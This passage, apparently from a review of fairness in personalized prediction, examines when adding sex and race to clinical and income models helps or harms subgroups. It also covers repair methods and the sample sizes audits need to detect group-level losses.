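A large group difference favors including race, but as in the case of one number per group, the difference has to exceed the typical error in estimating it. The race term in Zink and colleagues' model easily meets this condition, at more than four times its standard error on the log-odds scale. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a study of cancers and advanced growths that can precede them, the race term was less than half its standard error, so adding it could easily make predictions worse.

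Omitting race can make a large difference in breast cancer prediction. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, used data on 931,186 women. The rate of advanced breast cancer was about twice as high for Black women as for White women. Without race, the model predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred among Black women who had annual screening. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the share classified as intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5% when race was removed. The corresponding share for Asian women, whose risk is lower, rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

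With race included, predicted and actual numbers matched exactly in every group. A model with a term for each group usually matches the group averages in its own training data, so this match is not strong evidence of accuracy. But the shortfall without race is too large to be chance. Removing race lowered overall AUC only from 0.682 to 0.677, so the shortfall would have been hard to detect from AUC alone.

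The way a model includes race also matters. Zink and colleagues added one interaction, between race and family history, because they had reason to expect family history to predict cancer differently by race. A race term alone can miss such a pattern. In the study of advanced growths, the race term was close to zero, but family history was a significant predictor for European Americans and was left out of the separate model for African Americans. Khor and colleagues let race interact with every other predictor, and the model overfitted. The kidney coefficient was too rigid, because it applied the same correction to every Black patient, however sick or healthy.

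Coots and colleagues warn that including race can make errors worse when the recorded outcome is biased, for example because doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group. This problem may affect the hospital admission model of Licoppe and colleagues, which was trained on doctors' past decisions. Including race made the model miss more of the Black and Hispanic patients whom doctors had admitted.

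The accuracy of a model of a rare disease depends mostly on how many people in the data get the disease, so a group with many patients can still have too few cases. In the study by Zink and colleagues, which included 77,836 people, about 3,200 Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer. At the average rate for Black participants, only about 48 of them would have developed the disease within ten years. The weight the model gives to family history for Black participants depends on those few cases.

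## Auditing and repairing a mortality model for kidney injury patients

The colorectal cancer researchers compared models that each served every group, but a hospital can use different models for different groups. If adding sex and race improves predictions for white men and worsens them for Black men, the hospital can keep the personalized model for white men and use another for Black men. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

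### Six groups under two models

All the patients were on continuous dialysis, which cleans the blood slowly around the clock. The 78 features include age, blood tests such as sodium and creatinine, hours in intensive care before dialysis, and a score for organ failure. About half the patients (51.1%) died. The researchers trained a generic logistic regression and a personalized one with one-hot encoding of sex and race, then tested both on a fifth of the patients. They report 2,066 patients in the main text but 1,722 in the appendix, so the test set had about 410 or 340 people.

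Each generic error below is the sum of the personalized error and the gain. The last column shows the gain from a separate model trained only on each group, apparently also measured against the generic model.

| Group | Generic error | Personalized error | Gain (points) | Gain from a separate model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | 55.5% | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| White women | 23.9% | 21.9% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
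| Women of other races | 27.0% | 20.4% | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Black men | 26.7% | 29.4% | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| White men | 30.0% | 21.9% | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Men of other races | 23.4% | 25.3% | −1.9 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 28.5% | 27.1% | 1.4 | |

Adding sex and race to the model lowered its overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised the error for Black men and for men of other races. Suriyakumar and colleagues report both increases as statistically significant, which is hard to judge because they don't give the group sizes. One more error would add 2.7 points in a group of 37 and 1.9 points in a group of 53, so each increase could come from a single patient.

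The gains range from −5.2 to 6.8 points in the text but from −2.7 to 8.1 in the table. The overall gain also looks too small given the group gains. If white men were 30% of the test patients, Black men and men of other races would have to make up more than half for the average to be as low as 1.4, but the records come from MIMIC, a hospital database whose patients are mostly white.

Black women pass the rationality test with a gain of 3.5 points, yet both models do worse than random guessing for them. The fair use conditions only compare models, so they can't detect when every available model performs badly for a group. An auditor should check error rates as well as gains.

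Which groups count as harmed also depends on the measure. Black men's error rate rises, but their AUC improves by 0.020, the most of any group. White men's error rate falls the most, but their calibration error gets 1.4 points worse. A hospital that repairs the model for yes-or-no predictions would therefore change it for different groups than a hospital that repairs it for risk estimates.

The model also violates envy-freeness. According to the text, men of other races would gain 5.6 points by reporting any other race, about three times what they would gain from the generic model. In a one-hot model, a different answer about race only adds a constant to a patient's score. So the weights on the 78 features may be adequate for these men, and the cut-off may be in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off for this group would take less work than building a new model, although Suriyakumar and colleagues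 don't test it.

### Giving the harmed groups the generic model

The simplest repair gives every group that loses the generic model. Black men and men of other races get h₀, and the other four groups keep the personalized model h. Call the combination f. Then for each group,

R_g(f) = min(R_g(h), R_g(h₀)) ≤ R_g(h₀).

These groups don't overlap, so changing one group's model doesn't change anyone else's predictions. The repair replaces every negative gain with zero, so no group can end up with a higher error than under the generic model. The overall gain becomes Σ π_g max(Δ_g, 0), which is at least as large as before.

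This proof assumes the hospital knows the true group errors, but it has only estimates. Suppose the personalized model raises a group's error rate by 2 percentage points. If the group has 60 test patients and the two models disagree on 15% of them, the measured gain has a standard error of about 5 points. The measured gain will be positive in about 34% of audits, and in those audits the hospital will keep the harmful model and measure an average gain of 3.3 points. The repair still reduces the expected loss from 2 points to 0.7, but it no longer guarantees that personalization won't harm the group.

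The hospital could require stronger evidence by keeping the personalized model only where the measured gain is above 5 points. That cuts the chance of keeping the harmful model to about 8%, but a group that truly gains 2 points would lose that benefit in about 73% of audits. This tradeoff seems fair for an attribute like HIV status, which patients may not want to disclose, but less obviously so for sex, which the hospital knows anyway.

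This repair resolves the rationality violations but probably not the envy, although Suriyakumar and colleagues write that it resolves all fair use violations. Men of other races have an error of 23.4% under the generic model, but would have an error of about 19.7% if they reported a different race, assuming the 5.6-point figure is right.

They also suggest that the hospital could stop using race for men and still reduce the error by 1%, because the gains for Black men and men of other races would outweigh the loss for white men. Their table contradicts this. White men would lose 8.1 points and Black men would gain 2.7, so nonwhite men would have to outnumber white men by at least three to one to offset the loss.

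### Choosing the best of three models

A more ambitious repair is to also train a separate model for each group, then assign each group whichever of the three models has the lowest error. In the table, white men keep the personalized model, white women can have either the personalized or the separate model, and the other four groups get separate models. Every group gains at least 1.3 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues report an overall improvement of 6.2 points.

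That result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper appears to use the same test patients to pick the models and to score them. The generic model is one of the candidates, so the measured gain of the chosen model can never be negative. The results would therefore show that no group loses even if all three models were useless.

Picking the model that tests best for each group also exaggerates the gains. Suppose the three models are equally good for some group, and the measured difference between any two of them has a standard error of 5 points. Picking the best will produce an apparent gain of 3.0 points on average. In a group of 15 patients, the standard error is 10 points and the average apparent gain is 6. With about 400 test patients in six groups, the smallest groups will tend to show the largest false gains.

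Selection alone is unlikely to explain the reported 33.1-point drop in error for Black women, from 59% to 26%. The drop is also suspicious because, if Black women were 5% of the patients, their separate model had to estimate 79 weights from about 80 people and should have overfit badly. As with the larger intensive care dataset, some test patients may also have been in the training data.

Results for other kinds of model are inconclusive. Separate random forests lowered the error for all six groups, by 3.1 to 17.8 points, but separate neural networks raised it for all six, by 1.6 to 16.3 points.

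To get an unbiased score for each group's model, the hospital needs to test it on patients whose data weren't used to choose it. With so few test patients, the hospital could use half of them to choose each group's model and the other half to score it, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Joren and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for the final test and used the rest to train the candidate models, assign them to groups and check the assignments.

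### Splitting only some of the groups

Six separate models may be too many for 1,700 patients. Ustun and colleagues designed their 2019 method to split the population only as far as the data allow. It grows a tree, starting with one model trained on all patients. At each step it tries splitting one of the current groups by one attribute, such as dividing men by age while keeping all women together, and trains a separate model for each new group.

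To choose between possible splits, the method adds up a penalty for every comparison that rationality and envy-freeness require. The penalty is

4 exp(−n Δ̂² / 2),

where n is the group's size and Δ̂ is its measured gain over the alternative. For a 10-point gain the penalty is 0.54 in a group of 400 and 0.03 in a group of 1,000. The total is an upper bound on the probability that some group is worse off, and the method takes the split with the lowest total. It keeps every tree that it grows along the way. It then tests them on held-out data, discards any tree that significantly harms a group, and picks the one with the lowest worst-group error from the rest. The tests cover the finest groups, such as young women, even where one model serves all women.

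The method has a guarantee for new people as well. Both conditions hold with probability at least 1 − δ if every group's size satisfies

n ≥ [64 ln|H| + 4 ln(2m²/δ)] / ε²,

where |H| is the number of candidate models, m the number of groups and ε the group's smallest measured advantage over any alternative. For a score with ten weights that can each take eleven values, six groups, a 5-point advantage and 95% confidence, this requires about 625,000 people per group. So in practice the protection comes from the held-out test.

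On five datasets, trees trained by directly minimizing the number of errors had no significant violations in the test data. The same procedure with logistic regression had five, as many as training a separate logistic regression for each group. An earlier method by Zafar and colleagues had seven. The surrogate loss that logistic regression minimizes therefore seems to have mattered more than the tree. Minimizing errors directly can be slow, but here it often finished within minutes.

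The tree used two models for six groups in the sleep apnea data and nine models for twelve groups in the income data. Even with only two models, one sleep apnea group gained 30.8 points. The cautious approach limited gains in the re-arrest data, where no group gained more than 2.2 points. Fully separate logistic regressions gave one group there a gain of 11.5 points, but with three violations.

### What to do when the evidence is unclear

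Ustun and colleagues keep a tree unless there is significant evidence that it harms a group, which they call an optimistic viewpoint. They can therefore easily keep a tree that harms a small group, because a few dozen people rarely provide significant evidence of harm.

The participatory systems of Joren and colleagues leave out an attribute by default. People can choose to report it only if a test shows that doing so improves predictions. If a group is too small for the test to show this, its members keep the simpler model. The system must give people who report nothing predictions at least as accurate as the generic model's, and reporting an attribute must lower the expected error.

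The smallest version lets people report all of their attributes or none. A sequential version asks for one attribute at a time and shows the expected gain from each answer. Joren and colleagues tested both on six datasets, using logistic regression. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Dataset | One-hot error | All-or-nothing error | Sequential error | Worst group gain, one-hot | Worst group gain, all-or-nothing | Worst group gain, sequential |
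|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.3% | −1.1 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Cardiogenic shock (eICU) | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | −1.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Cardiogenic shock (MIMIC) | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | −0.9 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Colon cancer | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.1% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Lung cancer | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Intensive care (SAPS) | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 |

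Letting people opt out removed every group loss when tested on patients the researchers had not used to decide which attributes to request, but it changed the overall error by at most 0.2 points. The large improvements came from the sequential version, which can draw on many models, including separate ones for each group. However, that version significantly harmed one group in the MIMIC shock data.

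Some of these improvements are hard to believe. The sequential system lowered the error in the SAPS data by 10.6 points relative to the generic model, and every group improved by at least 4.3 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues used the same number of SAPS patients and the same four groups, but no group improved by more than 3.5 points with a separate model. Both teams chose from similar kinds of logistic regression, so the gap may come from differences in how they prepared the data.

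The requirement that reporting must help also applies only on average, so some patients can lose even when it is met. Joren and colleagues estimate that HIV-positive patients in the SAPS data gain 3.7 points by reporting only their HIV status. Those over 30 in this group gain 16.7 points by reporting both HIV status and age. The sequential system shows these older patients a gain of 21.5 points for adding their age after their HIV status. If all these figures refer to the same models, older patients who report their HIV status and then stop are about 4.8 points worse off than if they had reported nothing.

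Guessing a patient's group when they leave it blank isn't the same as letting them opt out. When the researchers guessed each SAPS patient's group from similar patients and used intersectional encoding, the error was 7.7 points higher than with the generic model.

Training 126 candidate models for the eICU data took only 6.5 seconds. The main limit is data, because each combination of answers needs enough people for training, assignment and testing. Retraining is also awkward once the system is in use, because people who decline to answer are missing from the new group data. Nobody had yet studied whether users understand the displayed gains. A patient on continuous dialysis may be unable to weigh them, in which case the staff would choose the model, much as in the repairs by Suriyakumar and colleagues.

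### Groups that overlap, and groups that nobody listed

All of these methods need a list of attributes at the start. Someone may discover later that the model does badly for, say, patients with liver disease, who also belong to one of the six groups. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a way to add such groups as people find them. Anyone may submit a group together with a better model for it. If the new model does better for that group on held-out data, it replaces the old one for that group only.

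If the group is a share μ of the population and its error falls by Δ, the overall error falls by μΔ. Suppose the hospital accepts only submissions that lower the overall error by at least ε, which it sets at one percentage point. Starting from an error of 28.5%, it can accept at most 28 submissions, however many people take part, because the error can't fall below zero.

When groups overlap, updating the model for one group can undo an earlier improvement for another. A new model for patients with liver disease, for example, also changes the predictions for Black women who have the disease, and may make them less accurate. After each update, the method checks every group it has already accepted against all earlier versions of the model. If an older version was clearly better for a group, the method returns the group to that version. With high probability, each accepted group's error then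 stays within ε/μ of the lowest it has had under any earlier version. If the process starts from the generic model, this guarantee is an approximate form of rationality.

For small groups the approximation is very loose. With ε at one point, a group that makes up 5% of patients could still lose 0.01/0.05, or 20 points. A smaller ε tightens the limit, but the number of held-out people needed for the basic guarantee is

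65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³,

where U is the number of submissions. A thousand submissions, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01 require about 690 million people, and the check on earlier groups pushes the number higher still. The number of submissions itself hardly matters, since a thousand times as many would raise the requirement by only about 65%. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that adding noise to the checks would reduce it by a factor of √(1/ε), here ten. Nothing like the full guarantee is available to a hospital with 400 test patients, though it could still use the update rule.

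The method doesn't protect groups that nobody submits, so a change that improves the model for women may harm older women until someone notices. It also can't help when the data lack the right features or the right people. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest treating a persistently high error as a sign that the group needs better data, which may be the most useful advice in the case of the Black women in the kidney study. They tried the scheme on census data and in a trial event with an undergraduate class, but they don't yet have a long-running program.

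*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* presents a method that needs no list of groups. It trains a small neural network to sort people into groups by their other features, and a logistic regression for each group. Training rewards each group's model for outperforming both the pooled model and the other groups' models. The network tended to put most people in one group, so the method also penalizes unequal group sizes.

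With two learned groups, the method was more accurate than a pooled model on all five datasets in the study, by between 0.6 and 3.5 points. It had no violations on the three datasets where the researchers compared it with methods from 2019. But three things limit this result:

- The researchers took those figures at the point of highest test accuracy, which is again choosing and scoring on the same data.
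- They compared their method with the 2019 trees that use logistic regression, and left out the trees with direct minimization, which also had no violations on those datasets.
- They defined the conditions for the two groups that the network had learned. Black men could be spread across both and lose in each without counting as a violation.

The theoretical guarantee has the same scope, and its proof assumes the models were fixed in advance, even though they were trained on the same data. A hospital concerned about Black men in particular still has to record race and audit the result.

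### Ranking and upkeep

Any repair that retrains a model shared by several groups can move a loss from one group to another, as intersectional encoding did in the eICU data. Assigning a model to each group avoids this, as long as the groups don't overlap and the hospital uses each prediction independently of the others.

Choosing each group's model by the AUC within that group can also make the overall ranking worse, which matters if a hospital ranks patients from all groups together. Suppose one group's model gives a score of 0.6 to a patient who dies and 0.5 to one who survives, while another group's model gives 0.3 and 0.2. Each model ranks its own two patients correctly, but the combined list puts the survivor with 0.5 ahead of the patient with 0.3 who dies. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't report an overall AUC after their repairs. Checking that all the models are well calibrated would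 make such ranking errors less likely, because a given score would then mean the same risk of death whichever model produced it.

The kidney hospital also has to monitor and update every model it uses. Giving harmed groups the generic model leaves it with two models, while choosing the best of three for each group leaves it with five. Four of those five are each trained on and used for a single group, and when treatment changes, the smallest group will take longest to supply enough new patients to update its model. A gain of 1.3 points for men of other races hardly seems worth maintaining a fifth model, especially since the gain was measured on the same patients used to make the choice.

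### Where the law rules out separate models

Everything above assumes that the hospital may treat patients differently by sex and race. This is allowed in medicine within limits, such as the American duty to check decision tools for discrimination. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American creditors to discriminate by race, sex, marital status and certain other traits, and lets them consider age only in limited ways. A bank could not defend a separate model for women just by showing that it makes fewer errors for them. Ustun and colleagues restrict their proposal to fields where using such attributes is legal and where groups benefit from accuracy. Their two datasets on re-arrest are odd choices by that standard, because the researchers prefer parity for sentencing.

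An opt-in system doesn't obviously solve the legal problem, since people who volunteer their sex would still be treated differently because of it. Learned groups look more promising because the model never receives the protected attribute. But in the re-arrest data, one of the two learned groups contained a much larger share of non-white men under 45. A lender whose learned groups followed race that closely could be accused of using them as a proxy for race.

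The same rules can hinder the audit. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend recording race to check a model even when the model doesn't use it, and telling people that it is recorded for this purpose. A lender that may not record the attribute can't compute any group's gain. If it may record the attribute but not use it in predictions, it can still find out for which groups its shared model performs poorly, then look for better features or a different loss. These changes affect every applicant, so the lender would have to recheck all the groups after each one.

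## Income and hospital-stay models: how much data an audit needs

Losses are hard to detect in small groups. In the kidney injury study, each reported loss could have come from a single patient. Two studies with thousands of audit records give more reliable results and also calculate how much data any audit would need.

### An income model that makes six groups worse off

In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) used Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained two logistic regressions on 24,720 records, one without group attributes and one with a one-hot encoding of sex, race and immigration status, and used another 24,720 records for the audit. The group names below are as printed in the paper.

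| Group | Audit records | Generic error | Personalized error | Gain (points) | Gain in training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, non-resident | 5,072 | 14.7% | 15.0% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| White women, non-resident | 945 | 10.3% | 10.7% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| White men, non-resident | 1,292 | 20.2% | 20.7% | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| White women, resident | 399 | 15.3% | 16.0% | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Non-White women, resident | 248 | 19.4% | 20.6% | −1.2 | 1.1 |
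| Non-White men, resident | 667 | 21.6% | 24.4% | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| White men, non-resident | 14,939 | 21.5% | 21.1% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| White men, resident | 1,158 | 22.1% | 19.3% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Everyone | 24,720 | 19.5% | 19.3% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Two labels appear twice, and no row is labeled as non-White non-residents of either sex. The rows with 945 and 1,292 records are probably those missing groups, since most people in the data are White. Under these labels, 90% of the records are also "non-resident", so someone may have swapped the two immigration categories.

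The overall error fell by 0.2 points, but six of the eight groups, which together make up 35% of the records, lost accuracy. The model made about 50 more errors on these six groups and about 92 fewer on the two groups that gained accuracy, both of White men. Four of the six lost accuracy even on the training data, where too little data cannot explain the loss. The other two gained accuracy on the training data but lost it in the audit.

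Most of these losses could be due to chance. People whom both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect a group's gain, so the uncertainty depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 5% of each group, the 2.8-point loss is more than three standard errors from zero, and the other five losses are less than one. If they disagree on 10%, even the largest loss is only 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is weak evidence given that there are eight groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed.

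### One hospital and two prediction tasks

When Cornelis and colleagues added age band and race to their hospital-stay models, the models became worse at predicting whether a non-White patient's stay would exceed three days, but better at predicting its length. The table gives the results for each group. The researchers rescaled the lengths of stay to have a variance of 1, so a gain of 0.01 in predicting length is 1% of that variance.

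| Group | Patients (over three days?) | Gain in error rate (points) | Change in errors | Gain in squared error (length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | 0.63 | 53 fewer | 0.0021 |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | 0.44 | 5 fewer | 0.0023 |
| Non-White, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 | 8 more | 0.0108 |
| Non-White, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 | 15 more | 0.0212 |
| Everyone | 13,337 | 0.26 | 35 fewer | 0.0051 |

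The results differ so much by task that a hospital has to audit each of these models separately, even though both use the same attributes and similar patients.

The gains in squared error are small. Cornelis and colleagues translate a gain of 0.002 into about 0.06 days per patient, which looks too large. If the squared error is near 1, lowering it by 0.002 reduces the typical error by about a thousandth of a standard deviation. That would equal 0.06 days only if lengths of stay had a standard deviation of 60 days.

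Another of their tables, for kidney injury patients, can't be right. It shows the squared error for predicting the time to the next dialysis falling by at least 0.34 in every group but rising by 0.009 overall. The overall change is a weighted average of the group changes, so the error can't rise overall if it falls in every group.

### Testing whether every group gains

Both teams judge a model by its smallest group gain,

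γ = min over g of [R_g(h₀) − R_g(h)].

The estimate of γ is −2.8 points for the income model and −2.16 points for the yes-or-no hospital model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues defend using the minimum gain across groups with the example of an attribute patients don't yet know, such as HIV status before a blood test. A patient deciding whether to take the test can't tell which group's gain will apply, but could reasonably weigh the possible gains by how likely each result is. Requiring a gain in every group is therefore stricter than the example supports.

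Noise tends to make the smallest estimate too low, as it does with worst-group accuracy. The supplement to Monteiro Paes and colleagues reports a loss of 9 points for Asian men in a dataset on re-arrest. The researchers measured this loss after resampling records to bring each group up to 1,000, but a group needed only slightly more than 20 real records to be included. In a group of 22, a 9-point loss is two people, and copying the group's records adds no information.

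To decide whether to approve a personalized model, an auditor can test two hypotheses:

H₀: γ ≤ 0, so at least one group does not gain;

H₁: γ ≥ ε, so every group gains at least ε.

The developer chooses ε, the smallest gain that would justify asking for the attribute. An auditor makes a type I error by approving a model when some group does not gain, and a type II error by turning down a model that gives every group a gain of at least ε. If the group that benefits least has a gain between 0 and ε, neither hypothesis holds, so the error rates do not cover that case.

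Both papers describe a simple test that approves the model if the estimated γ is at least ε. That threshold is too high. Suppose all eight groups truly gain exactly ε. Each estimate has about a 50% chance of falling below ε, so all eight reach it only about once in 256 audits, however many people the audit includes. A cut-off halfway between 0 and ε would avoid this problem.

Suriyakumar and colleagues instead test each group for harm. With the reversed signs in their paper corrected, the hypotheses are

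H₀: R_g(h₀) − R_g(h) ≥ 0, so the group does not lose;

H_A: R_g(h₀) − R_g(h) < 0, so the group loses.

With the sign as printed, an auditor would assume harm until the data showed a benefit, rather than assuming no harm until the data showed a loss, as intended.

For error rates, they recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the people on whom the two models disagree. If the group neither gains nor loses from personalization, each model should be wrong for about half of these people. The test measures whether the personalized model is wrong more often than chance would explain. An auditor who tests many groups also needs to correct for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of tests.

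Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If the two models disagree on four people in a group, the personalized model would be wrong about all four 6.3% of the time by chance, which is above the usual 5% limit. With five people the figure is 3.1%, so a group needs at least five disagreements. The sleep apnea test set had about ten women under 30, so the models would have had to disagree on about half of them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates similar limits for a different question, whether a model gives one group too many negative predictions.

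### Nineteen attributes and everyone on Earth

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every possible test. With d groups of m people each, even the best test has, in the worst case, an error of at least

1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

They apply the formula to an audit with 8 billion records, one for each person alive, and a required gain of 1 point. Nineteen yes-or-no attributes divide these people into 524,288 groups of about 15,000, and the minimum error is 97%. With 18 attributes, the minimum error is 13%. They conclude that nobody could reliably verify that a model with 19 or more such attributes benefits every group.

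The 97% figure for 19 attributes doesn't fit the main paper's definition of error, which is the average of the type I and type II error rates. Tossing a coin gives an average of 50%, so the best test can't have an average of 97%. The mismatch arises because the proof in the supplement adds the two rates without halving the sum. The correct average is at least 48.5% with 19 attributes, which is still barely better than a coin toss. With 18 attributes, the minimum is about 6%. The paper's 50% limit for a reliable test is likewise an average of 25%.

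Cornelis and colleagues derived a stronger bound on the average error that also covers unequal groups and numerical outcomes. Under this bound, 17 attributes are enough to push the average error above 25% in an audit of everyone on Earth.

Two possible populations show why 61,000 people per group aren't enough. In one, every group gains 1 point; in the other, all but one do, and the auditor doesn't know which group gains nothing. With 131,072 groups, many will look bad by chance. The auditor needs enough people in each group to distinguish the group that actually gains nothing from those that only look bad by chance.

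### From everyone on Earth to eight groups

For groups of equal size, Cornelis and colleagues turn their bound into a minimum number of people per group. To keep the average error at or below v, an audit needs

m ≥ ln(4d(1 − 2v)² + 1) / ln(1 + ε²).

At v = 25%, the numerator simplifies to ln(d + 1). Three yes-or-no attributes make eight groups, so the numerator is ln 9, or about 2.2. For a 1-point gain, the denominator is about 0.0001, so the audit needs about 22,000 people per group, or 176,000 in total. For a 5-point gain, it needs about 880 per group, or 7,000 in total. An audit that meets these minimums can still be unreliable.

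An average error of 25% is also a lenient standard. Researchers often plan for a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, an average of 12.5%. With that limit, the minimum sample size for a 1-point gain rises to about 29,000 people per group.

Two rules of thumb from Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2022) now look too optimistic. The first allows three attributes for a dataset of 50,000 records and a 1-point gain. Under the newer formula, two attributes require about 64,000 records, so such a dataset is large enough for only one. The second rule is to have more people in each group than there are groups, which for eight groups would mean at least nine people in each.

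As the number of groups increases, the number of people needed per group grows slowly, but the total grows quickly. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from six attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. Detecting a 1-point difference at a 25% error rate would require about 79,000 people in each group, or about 204 million in total.

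The bound is less informative when groups differ in size, because it averages a quantity that grows exponentially with group size, so the largest group dominates. For the yes-or-no hospital task, the bound rules out reliable tests only for gains below about 1.8 points. If all four groups had 696 patients, as many as the smallest has, it would rule them out for gains below 4.8 points. A developer who looks only at the 1.8-point figure could easily overestimate what the audit can show about younger non-White patients.

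A low value of the bound therefore doesn't show that a test is reliable. Cornelis and colleagues reject the null hypothesis for length of stay because the smallest gain, 0.0021, exceeds their threshold of 0.002 and the bound is below 5%. But suppose the gain varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in one of their examples. The estimate for younger White patients would then have a standard error of 0.0029, larger than the group's gain of 0.0023.

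The same team calculated that a heart disease dataset is too small to reliably test for gains below 11.6 points. That figure seems to come from the older version of their formula, and the version they prove gives about 23 points. The test set had about 91 patients, so the 5.9-point gain for men over 45 amounts to three people, and the 10-point gain for younger men amounts to one.

### How much of this is the worst case?

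These bounds describe the hardest population an auditor could face, as both teams acknowledge. In the populations used for the proofs, the two models disagree about every person. Real models usually agree on most people, and each agreement removes some of the noise.

In the more general form of the bound, ε² becomes ε²/q, where q is the share of people on whom the models disagree, so less disagreement lowers the minimum sample size. With 10% disagreement, the minimum for a 1-point gain in eight groups falls from 22,000 people per group to about 2,200. An auditor can measure q before collecting any outcomes by running both models on the same people.

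The question also matters. Testing one group that the auditor named in advance is much easier than verifying a gain in all eight. Suppose the personalized model raises that group's error by 2 points and the models disagree on 10% of people. The personalized model is then the wrong one for 6% of people and the generic model for 4%. With a one-sided test at 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the audit needs about

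(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 people.

With 1,540 people, the models disagree on about 154. If there were no loss in accuracy, the personalized model would be wrong in about 77 of those cases, and it would be wrong in 88 or more by chance less than 5% of the time. With a true 2-point loss, the expected number is 92, so the count will usually, but not always, reach 88.

The table gives the number of people needed per group when there are eight groups. The last three rows use the same 5% and 80% standards and assume 10% disagreement.

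| Purpose of the audit | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify a gain in all eight groups: minimum for any test, any disagreement rate | 22,000 | 5,500 | 880 |
| The same minimum with 10% disagreement | 2,200 | 550 | 90 |
| Verify a gain in all eight groups with McNemar's test | 12,700 | 3,200 | 500 |
| Show a loss in one group named in advance | 6,200 | 1,500 | 250 |
| Show a loss in a group not named in advance, with a correction for eight tests | 11,100 | 2,800 | 440 |

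An auditor doesn't need the Bonferroni correction to verify a gain for every group, because a model passes only if all eight tests succeed. But eight tests that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 17% of the time. Each test therefore needs a much higher chance of success, which requires more people.

For the yes-or-no hospital-stay task, Cornelis and colleagues required a gain of only 0.2 points, found that no test could have an average error below 40%, and concluded that the data can't show whether personalization helps or harms. That is right for a gain of 0.2 points in every group, but it doesn't settle whether the 696 younger non-White patients lost 2.16 points. If the models disagreed on 5% of these patients, the loss would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant even after correcting for four groups. If they disagreed on 10%, it would be about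 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. The team can calculate the actual disagreement rate from the predictions it already has.

A simulation by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also shows that an audit's error depends heavily on the size of the loss it tests for. They used the re-arrest data to create nine groups of 100 people each, in which the worst-off group lost about 9 points of accuracy. A test of whether any group lost accuracy had a 4% error. When they moved the cut-off to a 10-point loss, close to the true value, the error rose to 50%. With 1,000 people per group, it was still 9%.

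### When the audit cannot decide

An inconclusive test is often reported as "no significant loss", which sounds more reassuring than it should. Reporting a confidence interval is less misleading. With 10% disagreement, the 95% interval for the younger non-White patients runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 0.2. A hospital can't tell from this whether these patients lost accuracy, but a large loss is plausible and a large gain is not.

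Verdicts near the pass mark can also change for other reasons. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, with a pass mark of 0.05 for the gap between groups. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval contained the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Record counts can also overstate the number of patients in an audit. One comparison in the study used 43 and 31 hospital encounters, but these came from only 38 and 24 patients.

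An auditor who collects more data can't keep adding people and repeating an ordinary test until it becomes significant, because with enough repetitions it will do so even if there is no loss. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by treating the audit as a series of bets. They designed their method to find weaknesses in generative AI systems, but the idea also works for group gains.

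Suppose the auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each time the models disagree, the stake grows by 20% if the personalized model is wrong and shrinks by 20% if the generic model is wrong. If the group doesn't lose accuracy from personalization, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every person and stop as soon as it reaches 20. With 10% disagreement, this takes about 1,500 people on average for a 2-point loss, which is similar to the fixed test, and about 500 for a 4-point loss.

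A hospital that can't get more patients can use fewer attributes. Dropping one yes-or-no attribute halves the number of groups and roughly doubles their size. This makes the audit easier, but it can hide a loss of accuracy inside a larger group, and it gives up any benefit from the attribute.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

In a small group, the audit's starting assumption usually decides the outcome. Suppose a group has 50 people and the two models disagree on five of them. The result is significant only if the same model is right about all five. If the personalized model truly lowers the group's accuracy by 2 points, it has about an 8% chance of being wrong about all five. If it raises accuracy by 2 points, it has the same chance of being right about all five. So the audit will nearly always approve the model if it starts by assuming no harm, and reject it if it starts by assuming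 harm.

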